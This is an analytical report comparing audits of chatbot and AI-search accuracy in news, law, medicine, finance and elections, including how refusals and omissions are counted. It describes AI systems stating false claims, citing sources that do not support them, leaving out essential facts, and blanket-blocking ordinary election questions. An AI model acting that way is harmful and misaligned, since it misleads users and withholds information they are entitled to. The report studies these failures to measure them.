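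The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024, using 100 questions and 45 journalists, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. By the second round, the share of BBC-rated answers with a significant issue had fallen from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237), and refusals had fallen from 13 to one. The drop in significant issues is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests differed. The first round used paid versions of some products, while the second used free ones, which probably made the second test harder for the assistants. But the organisers chose the second set of questions further in advance, so it contained fewer developing stories, which assistants handle badly.

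The raters also had a stake in the result. Broadcasters are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their journalism, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one product but could not keep them from rating all four harshly. However, broadcasters that normally block the assistants from reading their websites removed those blocks while collecting answers, which helped the assistants.

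When asked about the results, OpenAI and Microsoft acknowledged that hallucinations are a known problem, while Perplexity claimed 93.9% accuracy for its "Deep Research" mode, according to The Truth International. The broadcasters had instead tested Perplexity's free default mode. They have since looked for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

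Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports a test in which Stanford University researchers put 2,100 multiple-choice news questions to each of six commercial chatbots between 9 and 22 February 2026. They generated the questions from same-day reporting by six regional BBC services. The chatbots answered 1,497 of 12,600 questions wrong, or about 12%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% right.

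The 12% cannot be compared directly with the broadcasters' 45% because it covers only the choice of answer, not sourcing or context, and a list of options makes a question easier. In a parallel test with free-form answers, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower.

More than 70% of the errors in the Stanford study occurred because the chatbot's search found no relevant page or because it answered from a page about a related but different fact. These errors affected Hindi most, where accuracy was 79.3%, compared with about 89% to 91% in the other five services. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. The page supported that answer, but the researchers marked it wrong. A benchmark that supplies the document, or gives every model the same search engine, cannot measure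 how often search causes errors in each company's product.

The choice of BBC stories also affected the comparison between products. The BBC tries to prevent AI companies from collecting its articles. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Companies that respect the BBC's restrictions were therefore at a disadvantage, whatever the quality of their models.

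### Fewer refusals, more false claims

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims in the news. It tests each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Dataconomy, *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses*, 2025). Analysts classify a response as a "debunk" if it refutes the claim, a "non-response" if it neither repeats nor refutes it, and "misinformation" if it repeats it, with or without a caveat (NewsGuard, *AI False Claims Monitor*).

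Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of chatbot responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero, according to the NewsGuard announcement quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The last three rows of the table are calculated from those figures.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
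| Non-response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |
| Repeated the claim or did not respond | 49% | 35% |

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate of false information measured by NewsGuard had doubled. But debunks also became more common, and NewsGuard's usual "fail rate", which NewsGuard (2025) defines as false claims and non-responses together, fell from 49% to 35%.

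The extra answers were less reliable than the earlier ones. Non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while debunks rose by 14 points and false answers by 17. If the two sets of claims were equally hard, more than half of the additional answers were false, compared with about a quarter of the earlier answers. This would be expected if the chatbots had previously declined the questions they found hardest. They also gained web access over the same year, which Axios gives as a second cause. Web search can lead a chatbot to a correction or to a site that spreads the false claim.

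The figures for individual products are much less certain because each chatbot received only 30 prompts, covering ten claims asked in three ways. In August 2025 Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its responses, Gemini in about 17%, Perplexity in 47% and Inflection's Pi in 57%, according to The Decoder. Those rates correspond to 3, 5, 14 and 17 responses. Claude's rate has a 95% interval of about 2% to 27% if the prompts are treated as independent, and the true interval is probably wider because prompts about the same claim are not independent. Chance could explain the gap between Claude and Gemini, but not the much larger one between Claude and Pi.

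In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of responses, down from 35% in August 2025, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The summary does not give a non-response rate, so the chatbots may have become better at debunking claims or may have started declining more questions again. NewsGuard tested the same 11 products in May 2026 and distributes the results through a request form.

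The failure rate in an earlier NewsGuard audit, on Russian disinformation, depends heavily on how refusals are counted. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that chatbots repeated the false claims in 181 of 570 responses (29 of them with a disclaimer), debunked them in 245 and refused to answer in 144. NewsGuard counted the refusals as free of misinformation, which gives a failure rate of 32%. The rate would be 57% under the definition in its later monitor, which counts refusals as failures. The Centre invited ten AI companies to respond to the findings, and none did.

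Chatbots also seldom decline questions about public services. In early 2026 the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, published a test of several models on more than 22,000 prompts, such as "How do I apply for universal credit?" It compared the responses with official government information. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, many responses were correct, but the models gave a response to every query, even when it was incomplete or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gave the false answer that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order, which could lead a parent to pay for an unnecessary legal process.

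The ODI emphasises the spread of quality more than any average, and describes a "long tail" of poor answers from every model. The models often added material that was not on the government's website, though some of it may have been true. When the researchers gave the models example answers to follow, the responses became shorter but less accurate, and concentrated on material that the official pages did not support.

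The ODI's test is only partly an audit of public products, because it included small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which organisations can download and run themselves. Its results are more relevant to a government department planning its own assistant than to someone using the latest version of ChatGPT with search.

### Questions written to provoke errors

One of NewsGuard's three prompt styles is neutral, and the other two push the chatbot towards the false claim. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because some people use chatbots to confirm their beliefs or to produce propaganda. That justifies testing such prompts, but not treating the average across all three styles as a typical user's risk. The average weights the styles equally, and NewsGuard offers no evidence that people use them equally often.

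The Stanford researchers measured the effect of misleading questions by altering one detail, such as who had made a statement, in questions about US and Canadian news. Four leading models each got between 88% and 96% of the original questions right. On the altered questions, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 got 19%.

Models that noticed a false premise did not always give the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but got only 55% of the answers right. Grok 4 flagged just 59%, but its search often found the correct facts anyway. Gemini therefore ranks above Grok on correcting premises but below it on final answers.

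Ordinary users make such mistakes too, especially about rules and numbers. In Which?'s consumer test *Can you trust AI?*, testers deliberately misstated the annual limit on a tax-free savings account as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the error, according to TechRound.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines, in a test conducted with NewsGuard. An audit of chatbots alone cannot show whether people would be better off using something else. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge a false narrative at all. A search engine failed only if the relevant links on its first page of results offered nothing but false information. Chatbots failed less often, even though a search engine needed only one accurate link to pass. The comparison assumes that a user would find and believe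 that link, so it probably understates the chatbots' advantage on these questions.

### Accuracy and support in Google's AI Overviews

For some searches, Google shows an "AI Overview", a generated summary with links to its sources, above the ordinary results.

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, measured the accuracy and support of Google's AI Overviews separately at the request of the New York Times. It entered SimpleQA questions into Google in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had moved the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. GPT-5 compared the answers with the reference answers, and Oumi's own checker judged whether the linked passages supported each sentence. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports results for 1,609 of the Gemini 3 overviews. About 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported.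 The remaining correct answers, 52% of the total, included at least one unsupported claim.

On the 158 questions for which Oumi could check overviews from both versions, the change of model raised the share of correct answers from 89% to 94% but lowered the share that were both correct and fully supported from 52% to 38%. This drop is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 158 questions are a small part of SimpleQA, and Oumi kept only those whose citations it could match to exact passages.

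The share of overviews that gave a correct answer but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. Webb's breakdown shows that these are shares of all 158 overviews. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the New York Times article, presents the 37% and 56% figures as shares of correct answers.

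A Google spokesperson told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes", saying that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Webb responds that each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about three points of each other. This answers the objection about errors but not the one about what people search for, since the corrected version uses the same kind of question.

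In a later study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery entered 55,393 trending US queries into Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 7.5% for political ones. Users still see the ordinary links when there is no overview, so a missing overview is not the same as a refusal.

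A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims, compared them with the cited pages, and classified 11.0% as unsupported. The pages did not mention 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission "orbits the Moon"; according to the cited source, the spacecraft would only loop around it.

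| | Webb | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | SimpleQA facts | Trending searches |
| Overviews checked for support | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Average claims per overview | 3 | 13 |
| Text used to check support | Cited passages | Full cited pages, except social media |
| Correct answers | 91% | Not measured |
| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11% |
| Overviews with an unsupported claim | 52% to 61% | 58% |

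Webb's rate of unsupported claims is three times as high, but the two studies found about the same share of overviews with at least one. The main reason is probably that they divided the text differently. Oumi checked whole sentences and counted a sentence as unsupported if any fact in it lacked support. Xu and colleagues checked single facts, so each overview had more claims that could be unsupported. Oumi also compared each sentence only with the passages that Google had linked to, so it would reject a claim that another part of the same page supported.

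The 11% may be too high because Xu and colleagues did not collect text from social media and video sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those sites supported every unmentioned or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. Pages cited for weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

The figure could also be too low. People checked 100 of the judge's labels and disagreed with two, both of which overstated how well the claim was supported. But only 20 of the 100 labels were for claims that the judge had labelled clearly supported, which make up 85% of all claims. If even 3% of those claims were in fact unsupported, the unsupported rate would be between 13% and 14%.

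Citing more credible sources might not do much to reduce unsupported claims. The sites that Google cited in its overviews had higher credibility ratings than those in the ordinary results, but a site's credibility had almost no relation to whether it supported the claims.

The New York Times article's widely repeated estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour depends on how many searches show an overview. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would produce about 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search had an overview. If only 13.7% did, as in the trending queries, the figure would be about 7 million. Both figures assume that people ask questions as obscure as SimpleQA's.

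### Answers that change from day to day

Auditors who ask each question only once cannot tell a persistent error from an occasional one. According to the Miami Herald, Google can generate a new overview each time it receives a query, so the same search may give a right answer and then a wrong one seconds later.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, studied how chatbots' answers change over time by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff rated repeated responses to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They assessed whether the responses were accurate, open about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent, and balanced on civic matters.

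Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and several described rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. The 22 questions are too few to estimate an error rate for UK users, but repeating them daily showed that a single answer can misrepresent how a chatbot usually responds.

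This kind of variation can make an unchanged product appear to improve or deteriorate. Suppose a chatbot has an 80% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly. In about 19 out of 20 tests, it would get between 20 and 28 right, for a measured error rate of 7% to 33%. NewsGuard uses 30 prompts per product, so a ten-point change in one chatbot's score between two editions may be due to chance. Asking the same questions on several days in each round would show how much the score normally varies.

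Publishing a fact check does not reliably correct chatbots' false answers. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact checks.

Companies also replace their models faster than people can rate the answers. The journalists in the EBU and BBC study sometimes needed several hours to check one response. The free version of ChatGPT used GPT-4o when the broadcasters collected the responses. The results came out in October 2025, and by the 16th of that month the free version used GPT-5.

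## Expert review of answers in law, medicine and finance

Judging a legal, medical or financial answer often takes professional knowledge, so some researchers have specialists read the answers instead of relying on a judge model. Their failure rates range from 1.5% of sentences in clinical notes to 57% of answers to money questions. The rates differ mostly because the specialists counted different things, and especially because only some of them failed an answer for leaving something out.

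### Legal research tools

LexisNexis offers American lawyers a research product called Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters offers them two, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each product searches a legal database and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that this design reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

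*Hallucination-Free?* tested such claims with 202 questions that were registered publicly in March 2024, before the tests were run. This prevented the researchers from picking questions that the tools happened to get wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam courses. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases. Thirty asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise.

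Graders with legal expertise marked every answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then checked whether each correct answer cited authorities that supported it, cited authorities that did not, or cited nothing. An answer counts as hallucinated if it is incorrect or its citations do not support it. It counts as incomplete if it is a refusal or a correct answer without citations.

| Tool | Correct and supported | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
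|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 18% | 47% |

The last column and the 18% for Ask Practical Law AI are calculated from the published figures. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often across all questions, but nearly half of the complete answers from Ask Practical Law AI were hallucinated. That product searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, which explains why it so often failed to give a complete answer.

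Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw had more opportunities to make a mistake. If both products had the same error rate per word, and errors were independent, the extra length would raise the share of complete answers containing an error from 21% to about 31%. Length may therefore explain nearly half of the gap between the two products. It cannot explain Ask Practical Law AI's rate, because that product's answers were the shortest.

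The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth person, who had seen only the written grading instructions, relabelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them (a kappa of 0.77). The false-premise questions did not inflate the failure rates, because the tools were most accurate on those. That accuracy may be partly due to a lenient rule, used only for these questions, that counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned finding no relevant sources.

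The researchers also tested GPT-4 without a search tool, and it hallucinated more often than the legal products. However, their prompt told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it less likely to decline questions it could not answer. The comparison may therefore overstate the products' advantage.

The graders applied a stricter standard of support than a test like FACTS Grounding does. If a tool retrieved a case from the wrong jurisdiction and summarised it accurately, they still marked the citation as unsupportive, because the case did not settle the question. Westlaw's tool made cruder errors, stating that a Nebraska court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do, and describing a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

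The dispute with the vendors is largely about definitions. *Hallucination-Free?* grants that LexisNexis's claim is true in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. By that standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would also be free of hallucinations. After the test, LexisNexis released a second version of its product and stated that "our promise is not perfection". It promised only that the linked citations are free of hallucinations. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times, then granted it after they published their first results.

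The rates are for products from the spring of 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones. HalluHard's legal results are newer, but they cover general models, not products built for lawyers.

### Clinical notes

Clinicians can check a clinical note sentence by sentence against the consultation it summarises. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for doing so. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. The paper reports a hallucination rate of 1.47%, or about 191 sentences, and an omission rate of 3.45%.

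These rates are averages over experiments, including some with prompts that the researchers later improved, so they do not describe any one product. But the software vendor Respan calls them "production" rates in a blog post. The models are also old, since Asgari and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in September 2024. Most of the researchers worked at Tortus AI, which supplies note-writing software to clinicians and has an interest in a low figure.

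Another company, the clinical AI firm Mendel, counted errors by whole summary and got a very different result. The medical news site MDedge reports that Mendel had GPT-4o and Llama-3 summarise patients' records and found at least one hallucination in almost every summary. TechTarget describes what appears to be the same study, which covered 100 summaries.

Counting whole summaries instead of sentences explains only part of the difference. If 1.47% of sentences contained errors, independently of one another, a 30-sentence summary would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one. The chance would reach 95% only at about 200 sentences. Few summaries are that long, so Mendel's researchers probably used harder records or a stricter definition of an error.

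*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, reports hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches the per-sentence rate from Asgari and colleagues, so it is not comparable with per-summary rates. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

### Citations in medical answers

When a chatbot answers a medical question and cites its sources, a reviewer has to check the reference as well as the claim. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, two reviewers sorted each citation into one of four classes:

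- The source is real and contains the information.
- The source is real but does not contain the information.
- The link leads somewhere other than the cited source, but the linked page contains the information.
- The source is invented and the information is not there.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that in SourceCheckup, an earlier test of medical answers, sound references did not always support the claims they were cited for, even when the model could search. HalluHard found the same problem. The paper adds that a source can support a claim and still be inadequate for the reader, for example because it is out of date or covers a different group of patients. Lawyers face the same problem when an answer cites a real case from the wrong jurisdiction.

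HalluHard's medical rates are more recent, but a judge model checked the claims, not clinicians.

### The BMJ Open audit

In an audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek), and two experts rated the 250 answers. According to HealthDay (2026), the experts classed 30% as "somewhat problematic" and 19.6% as "highly problematic", which gives the widely reported total of 49.6%.

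The researchers collected the answers in February 2025, 14 months before publication, so the audit describes products that the companies have since replaced. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, they also chose questions that resembled common health queries but were designed to push the models towards misinformation or advice that contradicts medical standards. The 49.6% is therefore probably well above the rate for ordinary health questions.

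Answer quality varied more by subject than by chatbot. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, while the overall differences between them could be due to chance. Grok gave more "highly problematic" answers than expected, with a z-score of 2.07. If all five chatbots were equally good, at least one would deviate that much nearly a fifth of the time, so this is weak evidence that Grok is worse.

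The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI. Their references were poor, with a median completeness score of 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list.

### The 57% failure rate in finance

In September 2026 several outlets reported that AI models get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a study by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms. Saturn tested 18 models on 121 questions about British pensions, tax, debt and savings, and asked each question five times. The 57% figure excludes one model that its developer had since retired. Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks* dates the study to July 2026 and says that an experienced paraplanner (someone who prepares research for financial advisers) ran the tests.

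An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, deadline and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential. If a question had eight such requirements and a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each, its answer would pass just 43% of the time. The average pass rate in the study was also 43%.

In *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026), models failed 46% of the time on the easiest questions and 88% on hard ones, which combined several tax rules and precise figures. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Claude Opus 5 with reasoning did best, failing 39% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, at 82%. The overall failure rate of 57% is an average over models, not users, so testing more free models would have raised it.

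Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) describes all the failures as wrong answers, but many were only incomplete. The table below gives Randall's breakdown of the failures. Its last column multiplies each share by 57%, assuming Saturn gave each failed answer only one label.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
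| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3% |
| Out-of-date rule | 2.3% | 1% |
| All other failures | 36.1% | 21% |

At least 5% of all answers therefore contained an invented or outdated rule. If every failure in the last row was also a false statement, such as a wrong calculation, the share of answers with a false statement would be about 25%. But Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* says that Saturn also failed answers for lacking a warning, so some of those answers may have had only that fault. The share with a false statement is probably between 5% and 25%, less than half the headline rate.

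One false answer about pension tax from Claude Haiku 4.5 could still have cost a saver £17,500. Saturn has a commercial interest in the comparison because its customers are advisers who compete with free chatbots. Its chief executive used the results to call for regulation of AI advice.

Two other studies of financial advice use measures that do not convert into a failure rate. For *Can AI answer your money questions?*, researchers at the consumer group Which? marked five free tools on their answers to 15 common questions. The tools scored between 58% and 67% for accuracy. Because the researchers gave partial credit, a tool could score 67% without giving any answer that would pass Saturn's test.

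MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote prompts asking chatbots for advice on spending and investing. The researchers compared the advice with an economic model of good financial decisions over a lifetime. The chatbots sensibly advised people to save while working and to hold diversified funds, but they adjusted poorly to shocks such as unemployment. A chatbot could give sound general advice like this and still often fail on the details of British tax.

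### Omissions

An *omission* is information that the answer should have included but did not. Entailment checks miss omissions because they only check whether the source supports each claim in the answer, not whether the answer includes each important fact in the source.

Suppose a patient with a chest infection tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin. If the generated note lists "no known drug allergies", an error that MDedge reports from real record summaries, an entailment check should catch it because the note contradicts the consultation. If the note describes the infection accurately but omits the allergy, it passes because every sentence has support, though the omission could do as much harm as the false statement.

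An omission differs from an evasive answer, which gives the reader none of the information asked for. In Saturn's tests, one answer to a question about which debts to pay first said to start with the highest interest rate, but did not mention that unpaid rent or council tax can lead to eviction or a visit from bailiffs. Because the answer was direct, it would probably pass a check for vague or unresponsive replies.

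Legal answers can mislead in the same way. Lexis+ AI stated that a Missouri law had made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, and cited a real case that describes the law, but left out that the court had struck the law down in that case. A checker that compared the statement with the passage describing the law would have approved it. The graders for *Hallucination-Free?* caught the omission because they knew to look for the court's decision.

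To find omissions, a reviewer has to decide what the answer should contain and then look for each item. Saturn's checklists list these items for financial questions. Omissions are harder to identify in a summary, because a good summary leaves out most of its source and reviewers can disagree about what matters. Software also has difficulty identifying omissions. The FACTS judge, for example, often wrongly flagged answers as incomplete.

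Omissions were more common than invented content in every study here that counted both. In the clinical notes, the omission rate was more than twice the hallucination rate. In Saturn's test, 55.5% of the failures were answers that were incomplete or lacked a figure, and 6.1% were invented rules. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of advice on treating strokes, reports an omission rate of 38.5% and a hallucination rate of 33.6% for models working alone. The rates fell to 24.5% and 20.6% when several model agents worked together, so reducing one kind of failure does not have to increase the other.

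Individual omissions tend to be less serious than hallucinations. Respan reports that 44% of the hallucinations in the clinical notes were "major", compared with 16.7% of the omissions. But even a low omission rate can mean more major errors in total, because the two rates have different denominators. The hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the note, while the omission rate is a share of what the note could have included, and a consultation usually contains far more sentences than the note.

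Doctors also leave things out. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compares generated notes with physicians' notes on a scale from 1 to 5. The generated notes averaged 4.00 for completeness and the physicians' notes 4.16. The gap in correctness was wider, with averages of 4.52 and 4.90. Although the average completeness scores were close, 8% of the completeness ratings for generated notes were only 2 points, compared with 2% for physicians' notes.

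### Which differences remain when the units match

The table puts the main results side by side. HalluHard's medical figures are for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with web search.

| | Failure rate | Unit | Checked against | Non-answers | Date of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research tools | 17% to 33% | Answer | The law and the cited authorities | Separate class, with uncited answers | Spring 2024 |
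| Clinical notes | 1.47% | Sentence | The consultation | Not applicable | 2024 or earlier |
| Medical record summaries | Almost all | Summary | The patient's record | Not applicable | 2024 |
| Medical citations (HalluHard) | 29% and 49% | Claim | The cited work | Contain no claims to check | Late 2025 |
| Health answers | 49.6% | Answer | The judgement of two experts | Two refusals, reported separately | February 2025 |
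| Financial answers | 57% | Answer | A checklist for each question | Would fail the checklist | July 2026 |

The failure rate reported for finance is nearly 40 times the rate for clinical notes, but the gap shrinks when both rates count whole texts that contain a false statement. If each note has 30 sentences, the clinical rate could mean that anywhere from 1.5% of notes contain errors, if all the errors are in the same few notes, to 44%, if no note has more than one. The financial rate falls to between 5% and 25% of answers. These ranges overlap with each other and with the legal rates, so the studies are not evidence that models make more false statements in one field than in another.

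A large difference remains within medicine. Models failed on 1.47% of sentences when they summarised a consultation, and on 29% or more of claims when they answered medical questions with citations from the web. Splitting the notes into single claims would not close this gap, because the rate per claim cannot exceed the rate per sentence if sentences contain similar numbers of claims. HalluHard's judge made mistakes, but too few to account for a twentyfold gap. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. A model writing a note is given the whole source, while a model answering from the web has to find its sources and read them properly.

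Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons across studies because the graders and rules stay the same. For example, Lexis+ AI hallucinated less than Westlaw's tool on the questions tested, and the models in Saturn's test did worse on hard questions than on easy ones.

The BMJ Open rate cannot be converted to any of the others. The experts judged each answer as a whole and could rate it "problematic" for being misleading even if it contained no false sentence. The questions were also chosen to provoke errors, which affects even the 19.6% of answers rated "highly problematic", and changing the unit would not correct for this.

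## Tests on questions that models tend to avoid

A model may fail to give information it has because of its training or because a filter blocks the subject. On subjects where this happens, published non-answer rates range from under 1% for ordinary medical questions to 98% for the election questions that researchers put to Google's Gemini in 2024. The subject and the product explain much of this range, but the rate also depends on which replies researchers count as avoiding the question.

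### Refusals, deflections and balanced answers

Suppose the invented town of Westbrook is about to vote on a rent cap, and someone asks a chatbot, "Would the rent cap on the Westbrook ballot help tenants?" The table sorts 100 invented replies.

| Type of reply | Example | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss ballot measures." | 4 |
| Deflection | "The county election office has information on every measure." | 12 |
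| General reply | "Housing policy is complex, and people disagree about it." | 14 |
| Balanced answer | "Current tenants would pay less, but new tenants might find fewer flats to rent." | 50 |
| Verdict | "Yes, because it limits rent increases." | 20 |

The chatbot avoids the question 4% of the time if researchers count only refusals, and 30% of the time if they count every reply that leaves the voter without the information. The balanced answer explains how the cap would affect two groups of tenants, so it is not evasive. A researcher who insisted on a yes or a no would still count it as evasive and report a rate of 80%.

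Published coding schemes differ in the same way. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a reply that also refuses safe related requests or scolds the user. Level 2, "soft/partial refusal", includes both replies that omit key details, which may be evasive, and replies that decline the exact request but offer a useful alternative, which may be quite helpful.

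Even open refusals are easy to miscount. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, searched for phrases such as "I can't" in replies from three small open models. The original search missed refusals that one model, Llama 3.1 8B, sometimes wrote with a curly apostrophe. In one set of replies, it found only 71 of 91 refusals, and all 20 it missed were in response to prompts about North Koreans. Correcting the search raised Llama's measured refusal rate for prompts about North Koreans from 1.15 to 1.76 times its rate for prompts about Americans.

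The opposite mistake is to count a lack of knowledge as avoidance. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, counts some replies as refusals even though they state that the model has no knowledge of the person. These replies may be warranted abstentions.

### Election questions

From 21 August to 2 October 2023, two European research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023), collected answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat about the Swiss federal election and state elections in Hesse and Bavaria. According to AI Forensics' *Prompting Elections*, local experts coded the results of more than 1,000 prompts. Bing Chat gave evasive answers 40% of the time, and a third of its answers contained factual errors. If both figures are shares of all answers and no answer had both faults, more than half of the non-evasive answers contained an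 error.

By the 2024 elections, companies had added filters that replaced the model's answer with a fixed message. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, measured how often these filters blocked answers in Copilot, the successor to Bing Chat. They wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about the European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election, and put each to Copilot twice in ten languages. Copilot blocked 93% of the prompts about the European election in English, but only 28% in Dutch and 23% in Greek. For the US election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German.

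The researchers also entered 100 queries by hand into Gemini and ChatGPT, in five languages. Gemini blocked 98% of them. ChatGPT blocked very few, but it sometimes said it had no data, and those replies were not counted as blocks. It also wrongly stated that no EU member state has compulsory voting.

Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues put 50 of the European questions to Copilot again in four languages. The share it blocked had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, a change the researchers discovered by chance. Block rates in the four languages were now much closer, but only because Copilot blocked far fewer prompts in the languages where the filter had worked best.

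The rate of non-answers varies by language and country. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) tested whether chatbots could judge political claims and found that they were more likely to give no response in Ukrainian and Russian than in English. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) put 24 prompts to Gemini for each EU member state, and Gemini answered 17 for Cyprus but only one for Poland.

Tests that bypass a product's safety filters can give completely different results. AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* reports that Gemini answered election questions when tested through its programming interface. Google replied that users of its app and website would not have seen those answers, because those products block election questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that the public version of Gemini had a clearly higher refusal rate than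 other models because of its safety filters.

Some studies drop refusals and analyse the remaining answers, which can hide unequal treatment. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict favourability ratings in the 2024 US election and left out models that declined to give percentages. Claude 3 Haiku declined to give them for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. An analysis of its predictions alone would show nothing unusual about Harris, because it made none for her.

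Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness, according to Fortune (2026). Such a score is hard to interpret without a refusal rate, because a model that refused every request from both the left and the right would also treat the two sides equally.

More recent refusal rates on social and political subjects are low. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models from July to September 2025 and found refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. This fits the fall in non-responses that NewsGuard found over the preceding year. But the questions covered social issues in general, so the low rates do not show that chatbots have stopped avoiding questions about elections.

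### Questions censored in China

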